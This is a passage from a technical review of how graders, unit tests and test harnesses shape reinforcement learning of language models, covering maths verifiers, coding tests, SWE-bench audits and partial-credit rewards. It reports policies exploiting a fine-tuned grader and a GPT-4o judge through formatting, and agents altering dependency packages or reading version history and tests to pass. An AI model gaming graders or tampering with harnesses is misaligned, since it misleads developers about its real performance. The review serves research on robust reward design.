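|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the team assembled because Prime Verifier misgrades answers to them. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because the team chose problems where the rule had already made errors.

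The evaluation graders could bias these scores in either direction. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and it may share some of TinyV's leniency. Prime Verifier graded the other three tests, and it may have rejected correct answers in forms that only TinyV had rewarded.

TinyV added only 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict was about as accurate, but training took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71. Huang's grader was about the same size as TinyV but reasoned at length, which probably explains much of the difference between its 25.7% and TinyV's 6%.

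### When the answers are complex

A model matters much more when the answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built the Principia Collection, a training set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems. Every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. Such answers have many valid forms, and a policy can't avoid them by writing a plain number. Math-Verify rejected one correct formula because the formula used m as the index of a product and the reference used n.

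The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on this collection and on DeepScaleR, with three graders for each: Math-Verify; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for grading; and GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model from OpenAI. The scores are averages over tests with complex, numerical and multiple-choice answers. The untrained model scored 13.31.

| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
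|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of grader changed the score by less than 2 points on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers, but by 22 points on the Principia Collection. There, general-verifier left the policy worse than before training, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

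Aggarwal and colleagues separately collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed, and human annotators decided which was right. The published precision and recall imply that general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 of the correct answers, but general-verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones, compared with 2 for GPT-OSS-120B. False positives are therefore a more likely cause of the training failure than missed correct answers. The researchers conclude that even slight imperfections in a grader can badly damage training, though they did not track an oracle reward that could show whether the policy was exploiting general-verifier.

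By the same calculation, 88 of the 93 answers that Math-Verify accepted in this set were wrong. The team had picked cases of disagreement, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it shows that the near-perfect precision of rules on ordinary maths answers may not extend to complex ones. These wrong acceptances may also help explain why training with Math-Verify on this collection lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 12.5% to 5.5%, since a grader that was only too strict should have slowed learning rather than reduced accuracy.

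GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had written the problems, and the reference answers were the majority vote of its own eight attempts. The references it compared with the policy's answers therefore followed its conventions for writing answers.

Strong models also accept some wrong answers. o3 was right in 94% of the 168 disagreements, but *Hybrid Reinforcement* gives an example in which o3 accepted a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

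### A more accurate grader that ruined training

Elsewhere, General-verifier improved training on three datasets as the second stage of Huang's hybrid grader. Another fine-tuned grader had looked like an improvement but failed on all three.

Huang and colleagues made that grader from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model in their successful hybrid. They had the model judge each sampled answer several times, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of those judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, whose verdicts they treated as correct. On answers that the rule had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

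To track the policy's true performance, they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o's grades as an oracle reward. With the fine-tuned grader, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close until about iteration 450. The training reward then rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the maths tests collapsed. With the original model or the rule alone, the two rewards stayed close. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence with their smaller model-based grader for code.

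The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, so it understates the final damage. The first two rows give averages over six maths tests, and the last row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rule only | Rule + general-verifier | Rule + the team's fine-tuned grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
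| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On Skywork-OR1 the rewards separated at about step 400, and on WebInstruct-Verified at about step 200.

Putting the rule first gave no protection. An answer that fools the model doesn't match the reference, so the rule rejects it and passes it on to the model. This weakness didn't show up in the figures from before training, which measured the grader's errors on answers that ordinary models had written. Once the policy found an answer that the grader accepted for any problem, φ was no longer a small constant and rose as the policy used that answer more often.

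The original model may not be safe either. It also did badly when Huang and colleagues tested it on misleading answers, and they suspect that their policy was too weak to find the model's flaws.

### Graders that only give a verdict

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model-based grader. A generative grader writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, while a discriminative grader gives the verdict directly. The grader that failed was generative. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same policy with xVerify, a discriminative grader with 3 billion parameters, as the second stage.

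In that run, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 21.7% near the end of training, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint with the original small reasoning model.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. Misleading text in an answer can steer a generative grader's reasoning towards the wrong verdict, whereas a discriminative grader writes no reasoning. Training may also matter, because a discriminative grader learns only to separate correct from incorrect answers and so may learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text. A generative grader has to learn to write whole explanations and may pick up misleading stylistic cues.

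Model-based graders can accept answers with no content, and in the team's tests most generative graders did so far more often than xVerify. This supports the distinction, but the training experiment can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the graders. xVerify was twice as large as the grader that failed and had different training data. General-verifier, like the grader that failed, is generative and fine-tuned, but it improved the scores in all three of Huang's settings.

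A grader can also resist exploitation without improving training much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but as a training reward it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

### A judge gamed by accident

A direct verdict did not protect the judge in a case that Su (2026) discovered by accident and describes in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su was comparing reward mixtures for four models. Part of the reward came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

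Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, and its measured accuracy jumped after about step 400. It rose from around 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions the model had not trained on. The same GPT-4o judge graded both sets.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% passed this check. On HotpotQA the figures were 50.7% and 16.0%. The post does not explain why the 31.3% on SimpleQA is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The model's responses had become longer, with headings, bullet points and invented background information, but the model had not learned more facts.

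The judge's errors were systematic. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, and it gave at least 95% of them the same verdict every time, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have removed the errors.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to responses from several models without changing the answers, and graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and most other models gained between 7 and 13 points. This suggests the judge gives higher scores to structured text. The test would have been stronger if Su had repeated the reference check afterwards, because a more knowledgeable model may correct an answer while reformatting it. The gains were mostly larger when a stronger model did the reformatting, which is consistent with this.

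Su also writes that reformatting hardly changed the score of the model that had gamed the judge. That was true in the second test, with the stronger model, but in the first test the score on SimpleQA rose by 10 points.

Su replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem has not returned in many later runs. That is encouraging, but the old prompt had failed in only one of 16 runs, so most of the later runs might have avoided the problem with the old prompt too.

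The case weakens Huang's first explanation, since the policy exploited a judge that wrote no reasoning. It is compatible with the second, because GPT-4o is a general model not trained specifically to classify answers. The case also suggests giving graders only the extracted final answer, as the maths experiments did. Su's judge read responses full of formatting and background information, which gave the policy more room to influence the verdict through style.

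### Weighing rules against models

The best evidence for rules is that the policy did not learn to exploit their errors. In Huang's runs, the reward from Math-Verify stayed close to the oracle reward throughout, and about 2 points were lost to its strictness on ordinary maths data. Rules can also be more accurate from the start. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J was therefore 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

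The best evidence for model graders comes from the Principia Collection, where replacing Math-Verify with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score from 16.30 to 31.80. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a developer with only a rule-based grader would not choose to train on this data. The same policy reached 28.67 when trained on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify, so the strong grader and the harder problems together added about 3 points. They added more on the tests with complex answers, where the score rose from 24.14 to 29.66. The case for a model grader is therefore strongest when the developer wants the policy to produce such answers.

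Leaving out every problem that a rule can't grade can also make training less effective. In Xu's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.64% on HardVerify-Math after training on Big-Math with Prime Verifier, but only 53.01% after training on DeepScaleR with the same grader. The two collections differ in other ways, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.

Using a weak model as a grader can be worse than using no model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while graders with 92% or more improved it. General-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B fit this pattern on the Principia Collection, where they agreed with human annotators 83% and 95% of the time, respectively. But accuracy depends on which answers a test includes, so neither threshold applies to another dataset without new measurements.

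Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where both precision and recall are high, and adding a discriminative model as a second stage where the rules miss too many correct answers. The more correct answers the rules miss, the more false positives a model can add before J falls. On WebInstruct-Verified, Math-Verify missed 53% of correct answers. If a model recovers half of those, J rises as long as the model accepts fewer than about 26% of wrong answers, compared with 3.5% in the earlier example. During training, a developer can estimate how many correct answers the rules miss by rechecking a sample of their rejections. But the calculation holds only while the model's error rate stays stable, and in Huang's failed run the error rate changed after 450 iterations.

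## Building unit tests that reject wrong programs and accept right ones

Equivalent answers cause less trouble when grading programs than when grading maths, because the grader runs the code and checks the output. Two correct solutions can look very different and both pass. Most of the errors come from the tests. A suite accepts wrong programs if it has too few tests or only easy ones, and it rejects correct programs if it is tied to the details of one solution.

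### Three tests and a wrong program

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. An invented solution and its tests might look like this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([9, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([5, 8]) == 5
```

The program passes all three tests but is wrong. It doesn't remove duplicates, so for [7, 7, 3] it returns 7 instead of 3. None of the tests contains a repeated number, and adding [7, 7, 3] as a fourth test would catch the mistake.

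The same task can also have tests that are too strict. The task doesn't specify what to do with [6], which has no second-largest value. If the reference solution crashes on that list and a test requires the crash, a program that sensibly returns nothing will fail. A test that calls a helper function from the reference solution will also fail every correct program that doesn't define that function.

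Adding tests to a suite makes it more likely to reject wrong programs, but can also make it more likely to reject right ones. Suppose a bug shows up on a share d of inputs, a share e of tests are faulty, and tests are independent of each other in both respects. A suite of n tests then misses the bug with probability (1 − d)ⁿ and contains at least one faulty test with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If d is 5%, going from three tests to 100 cuts the chance of missing the bug from 86% to 0.6%. But if e is 1%, it also raises the chance that the suite contains a faulty test from 3% to 63%. When a program must pass every test to earn the reward, one faulty test can make a problem unsolvable. Running each new test on a solution known to be correct catches most such faults.

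### Training on weak tests and on faulty ones

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried training with tests that accept wrong programs and with tests that reject right ones. AceReason-Nemotron is a pair of NVIDIA reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained first on maths and then on 8,520 contest programming problems. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test within the time limit.

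The team had selected these problems to keep both error rates low. They removed problems with several valid outputs, because the grader compares each output with a single stored answer and would reject the other valid ones. They also chose tests that covered edge cases and very large inputs. They then ran two experiments in which they added worse problems to the training data.

In the first, the added problems had faulty tests, or at least tests the team couldn't verify. For some problems, even the official solution failed the tests. Accuracy on new problems levelled off early, below what the model could otherwise reach.

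In the second, the added problems had weak tests. Some came from the training set of DeepCoder, another open model, where the team had found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. Accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training.

The team conjectures that faulty tests made the model abandon correct algorithms, which it then lacked on similar new problems. This can only happen when some other program still passes. If a faulty test rejects every program, the problem just wastes rollouts. The team also suspects that the model learned from the weak tests to ignore edge cases or to write brute-force programs that are too slow for a full set of tests. Both experiments changed the mix of problems as well as the tests, so part of the effect may come from the problems.

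### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang avoided this confusion in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by changing only the tests. Two sets of runs trained on the same 250 MBPP problems with the same settings. One set used the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. The other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, a later extension with about 105 per problem.

Zhang wrote down the design and the main criteria before running the experiment. Each set had five runs of 400 steps with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 problems they had not trained on.

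Qwen's training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the new problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The weaker original tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the model.

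The bound is less reassuring because training gained only about 2 points in total with either set of tests, and a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that. For Llama, the bound on the new MBPP problems alone exceeded 1.5 points.

### How many of the false positives were real bugs

A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones may still be correct, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs under written rules. By this count, 47.57% had real bugs (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to correctness. Some extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task ruled out, or accepted only one of several reasonable conventions, and some programs ran out of time.

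Under an earlier version of the rules, the share of real bugs was 68.84%. That share fell as the audit found more failures that the program had not caused. A developer who treats every disagreement between two test suites as a bug would overestimate how lenient the smaller suite is.

Zhang also tested whether a check that takes little compute could predict, before training, where the false positives would occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and both test suites were run on them. A problem's leakiness was the percentage of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. The check flagged 77 of the 250 problems. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The other two models gave similar results.

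| Model | Correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | Flagged minus other problems (points) | False positives with real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 | 63% |

Llama's 63% is the least certain of the three shares because its audit was less thorough and some of the failures were programs with invalid syntax.

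The false positives were concentrated in a few problems. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives, so a developer can use the audit to decide which tests to fix first.

Training didn't make the false positives more common, as they made up about 15% of Qwen's rewarded programs at both the start and the end. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the 55 buggy programs on the problem with the most persistent errors were all different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit. The follow-up runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama showed no increase either, though a small one could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

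This result is milder than the wrong rewards might suggest. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. But the mistakes differed from problem to problem, and rewarding one taught the model little it could use on other problems.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The models Zhang trained had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. The models Chen trained had 7 or 14 billion, reasoned at length and had already been through reinforcement learning on maths. A more capable model may be better at finding gaps in the tests.

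Training length may also matter. The drop in Chen and colleagues' experiment came partway through, so a shorter run could have missed it. Zhang's longest runs lasted 800 steps and reused the same 250 problems.

The most important difference is probably the kind of error. On contest problems, a model that habitually ignores edge cases or uses brute force can earn rewards on many weakly tested problems. Egashira and colleagues built errors into the grader and showed how much harm such a shared property can do. The wrong MBPP programs had no such property in common.

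Zhang's study is the stronger evidence about the effect of tests alone, because it changed only the tests and repeated the runs. But it applies only to small models and short tasks, and Chen's result is a reason not to extend its findings to long training on contest problems.

### Generating tests with a program

A third study used contest problems and models with 7 billion parameters. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, built a system that writes programs to generate tests instead of writing the tests directly. It works in four steps:

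1. A language model reads the problem and writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits.
2. The model writes a generator that produces typical inputs, edge cases and complex inputs.
3. The validator discards invalid inputs, and a trusted reference solution computes the correct output for the rest.
4. Models of different sizes write flawed solutions, and the system keeps the tests that expose them, along with the longest and shortest inputs.

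The reference solution, not the language model, produces the expected outputs, which protects against false negatives. The large inputs catch programs that give the right answer too slowly. The last step cuts each suite to about 20 tests, a fifth of its original size, because running code is slow. Chen and colleagues needed 552 seconds to grade 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds for 1,024 maths answers.

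With the best language model, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests from TACO, a collection of contest problems. The comparison somewhat favours Themis because the wrong programs came from the same method that helped select its tests.

The researchers trained four Qwen models with each set of tests. Averaged over three programming benchmarks, models trained with the new tests scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher. One model's published average is 56.7, but its component scores average 53.9, so this range uses the corrected figure. The system dropped some problems for which it couldn't produce good tests, so the training problems weren't exactly the same for both sets of tests.

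The weakest tests in the study came from KodCode, a synthetic collection. On 10,000 random KodCode problems, the reward quickly approached 1, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the average score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7. Ye and colleagues attribute this to false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7, and adding the generated tests raised it to 58.8. Only the second gain is clearly due to the tests, because the first step also removed easy problems.

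### Tests from real software projects

For larger tasks, developers often reuse tests from real projects. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python software. A model reads a bug report (an issue) and writes a set of code changes (a patch), and the grader runs the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. R2E-Gym is a training environment built in a similar way.

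Programmers usually write these tests to confirm that a fix they already have works and keeps working, not to grade other attempts. The tests may therefore miss other ways to get the fix wrong, and they may depend on details that aren't in the issue.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that the tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The same was true of 2 to 4 of 16 tasks in R2E-Gym. That count is a range because the stored files for two tasks were too incomplete to tell whether the accepted patches were correct.

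The 22.4% includes some patches that may be valid alternatives. If only differences on a case that the issue describes count, the number falls from 11 tasks to 4. A more thorough search for wrong patches raised it to 28 or 29, so the acceptance rate depends on the search as well as the tests. Checking against the reference fix also matters, because the first version of the audit counted 14 tasks, including three that had accepted only the correct fix.

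Tests that accept a wrong patch won't necessarily reward one in training, since the policy may never write it. So Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 such patches, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. Model reviewers judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong and most of the rest to differ harmlessly, for example in formatting. The share of wrong fixes was 5.4% in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a sample from a newer NVIDIA collection. One wrong fix set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, even when the option meant to prevent that was on.

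These shares are well below the 22.4% of tasks that accept some wrong patch, and they are better estimates of how often tests reward wrong work at the start of training. The share of vulnerable tasks gives an idea of how much further training could raise that rate.

### Narrow and wide tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked mainly for tests that reject correct programs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4% of these problems.

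The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was narrow tests, which enforce one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A programmer can fix the bug without creating that function, but the tests will then fail with an import error before checking anything.

Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

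OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover every problem. Rajan's sample was also unrepresentative, since it came from only two of the 12 projects. The two audits are compatible because the same benchmark can accept wrong patches on some tasks and reject correct ones on others.

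Narrow tests can also reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not.

Both audits measure faults in the tests, but neither involved training a model, so they don't show how much those faults would change what a policy learns.

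### Repairing the tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after a similar audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions left out requirements. Human reviewers also judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that covered too little.

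Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up decides the score, whatever the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions reveal the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
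| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

When the tests required something unstated, the engineers usually added it to the instructions. This makes the tests fair without weakening them. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the revised instructions. The repair counted only if that solution passed the tests.

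Weak tests were harder to fix. Apart from adding one assertion, the engineers didn't write new tests, and they discarded the tasks whose tests they found inadequate. Rajan later sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. The repair had dealt mainly with tests that rejected correct patches.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that stronger tests improve training on such tasks. The study started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections, including R2E-Gym. Of these, 17,861 passed the standard check, in which the tests must fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. But 5,351 of the tasks that passed (30%) still gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch.

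Liu's team strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The copy trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps.

During training, however, the model appeared to learn more with the original tests. The software retired a task once all eight rollouts had passed its tests. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the stronger ones. As in Zhang's experiment, the weaker tests exaggerated progress, but here the model also learned less with them.

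The gain is probably larger than a typical developer would see, because every task in this comparison started with weak tests. Each copy also had only one training run. Still, the result suggests that Zhang's small difference on MBPP doesn't carry over to long tasks, where a program can be wrong in many more ways.

In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues removed tasks where the issue, the tests and the reference fix disagreed, and rewrote 1,233 issues that left out something the tests required. Training on the 7,500 remaining tasks gave better results than training on 7,500 rejected ones at every checkpoint they compared. The benefit was less clear in the final models. The 4B model trained on the remaining tasks reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 62.0% for an earlier model trained on unrepaired R2E-Gym tasks, but the team also used that benchmark to choose checkpoints. Both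 models scored 38.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, and the earlier model scored slightly higher on the repaired version, 60.5% to 59.7%.

### When models write the tests

Strengthening thousands of suites by hand would be too expensive, so developers ask language models to write the new tests. Many of these tests are wrong. In Rajan's repair experiment, 105 model-written tests either passed or failed on the reference fix, and 65 of them (61.9%) failed. The faults included wrong import paths and a check that expected the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding such tests without checking them would have made the suite reject correct programs.

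Running every new test on the reference fix removes these failures, but a test that passes this check can still accept the wrong patch it was written to block. Rajan also asked a language model to judge whether each test would block its wrong patch. Running the code could check 61 of the model's "yes" verdicts, and only 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference fix, and in 16 it accepted both patches. In one run the model classed seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one.

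*SWEPatchTest* (2026) found a similar result when it examined whether model-written tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of the test suites did both.

A new test must therefore be run to check that it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-agent-LM's training data. However, a single reference fix is not enough to show that a test is fair, because a test that requires the helper function from that fix passes both checks and still rejects other correct solutions. Running the test on several correct solutions written independently, as Dan's second engineers did for the instructions, would expose that fault.

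### Weak tests and alterable test harnesses

Better tests do not help if the policy can alter the test harness, the software that prepares the code, runs the tests and records the result. A wrong program can pass a weak test within the rules, but a policy that can alter the harness can get a pass by interfering with the grading.

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the tests in the same container (an isolated computing environment) where the agent had worked. Before running them, it restored the test files but not everything else that could affect the result. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass without editing any source code. They also saw real agents alter software packages that the project depended on, and these changes did not appear in the submitted patch.

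They solve this by saving only the agent's patch, applying it to a fresh copy of the original container and running the tests there, so the agent never has access to the environment that produces its grade.

An agent can also pass the tests by looking up the answer. When Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen model access to the project's version history and the internet, it used them, or read the tests, in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro. It scored 65%, compared with 50% when they blocked access to the history and the internet. They apply the same restrictions during training.

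Harnesses can also be too lenient. Many repair an agent's malformed commands so it can continue, and if the task then succeeds, training reinforces those commands too. In one of Liu's runs, the reward reached 74.5% and then began to collapse as formatting errors spread. A run that also checked the raw text of each command and gave no reward for malformed ones did not collapse. Math-Verify's guide gives similar advice about broken LaTeX.

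Cheating on tests may also affect behaviour outside the task. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found that models that learn to cheat in the coding environments used for real training can become more broadly misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways that conflict with what their developers intend. Rajan and Zhang both cite this study, and Zhang suggests that weak tests may be less dangerous in this respect because the wrong programs that pass them are honest attempts rather than cheating. The MBPP experiment did not test that idea.

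## Choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing reward

Even with sound tests, a developer has to decide how to combine several test results into one reward. An all-or-nothing (binary) reward gives credit only to programs that pass every test. On a hard problem, where every rollout usually fails at least one test, this leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Partial credit rewards each test passed, so failed programs can receive different scores, but the one with the higher score may be further from a correct solution.

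Groups without a signal are common. If a policy fully solves a problem 5% of the time, every rollout fails in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with a binary reward and found that rewards were typically identical within 60% to 70% of groups.

### Four ways to score a program

Suppose a problem has K tests. Let s_k be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The binary reward and the pass-rate reward are

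$$R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every } s_k = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Two other rewards run the tests in a fixed order and count only the m tests that the program passes before its first failure:

$$R_{\text{linear}} = \frac{m}{K} \qquad R_{\text{squared}} = \left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^2$$

A program that fails only the third of ten tests gets a pass-rate reward of 0.9, a linear reward of 0.2 and a squared reward of 0.04. If it fails only the last test, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81.

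The pass-rate reward is still in use. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), for example, trains a model to revise its programs over several turns and uses the share of hidden tests passed as the reward.

### Six shortcuts and two near-solutions

In an invented problem, a program must find the length of the shortest path between opposite corners of a grid, going around any walls. Only two of the ten test grids have walls. The policy produces eight rollouts, none of them fully correct. Six ignore walls and calculate the distance from the grid's width and height, so they pass 80% of the tests. The other two search the grid properly but swap rows and columns in one line of code, so they pass only the three tests with square grids, or 30%.

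The average pass rate is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.217. Under GRPO, each of the six shortcuts gets an advantage of (0.8 − 0.675)/0.217 = +0.58, and each near-solution gets (0.3 − 0.675)/0.217 = −1.73. The update makes the policy more likely to ignore walls and less likely to search the grid, even though the near-solutions need only a one-line fix. With a binary reward, all eight rollouts get 0 and the group produces no update.

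Squaring the rewards doesn't change the advantages here. If the square grids come first and the walled grids last, the squared rewards are 0.64 and 0.09, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. When a group has only two reward values, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages under GRPO.

Partial credit also changes the update when a full solution is present. Suppose one of the six shortcuts is replaced by a correct program.

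| Rollout | Binary | Pass-rate | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution (1) | +2.65 | +1.25 | +1.57 |
| Ignores walls (5) | −0.38 | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| Right search, one bug (2) | −0.38 | −1.67 | −1.59 |

The binary reward reinforces only the correct program. Both forms of partial credit reinforce it less and also reinforce the shortcut. This example is deliberately unfavourable to partial credit. If the near-solutions had passed more tests than the shortcuts, partial credit would have improved the policy, while the binary reward would still have given no learning signal for the first group. The choice depends on how often the pass rate correctly ranks the failed programs that occur in practice.

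### A direct comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in four pairs of runs, changing only the reward within each pair. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem.

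Three pairs used GRPO. The fourth used RLOO, which, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table gives results on 403 test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
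| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On pass@1, three of the four pairs are practically tied, and the binary reward scored 2.2 points higher in the fourth. On pass@16, it scored about 2 points higher in all four. That gap is only about eight problems, and the scores have no error bars, but the agreement across four pairs suggests that partial credit really does lower pass@16 slightly.

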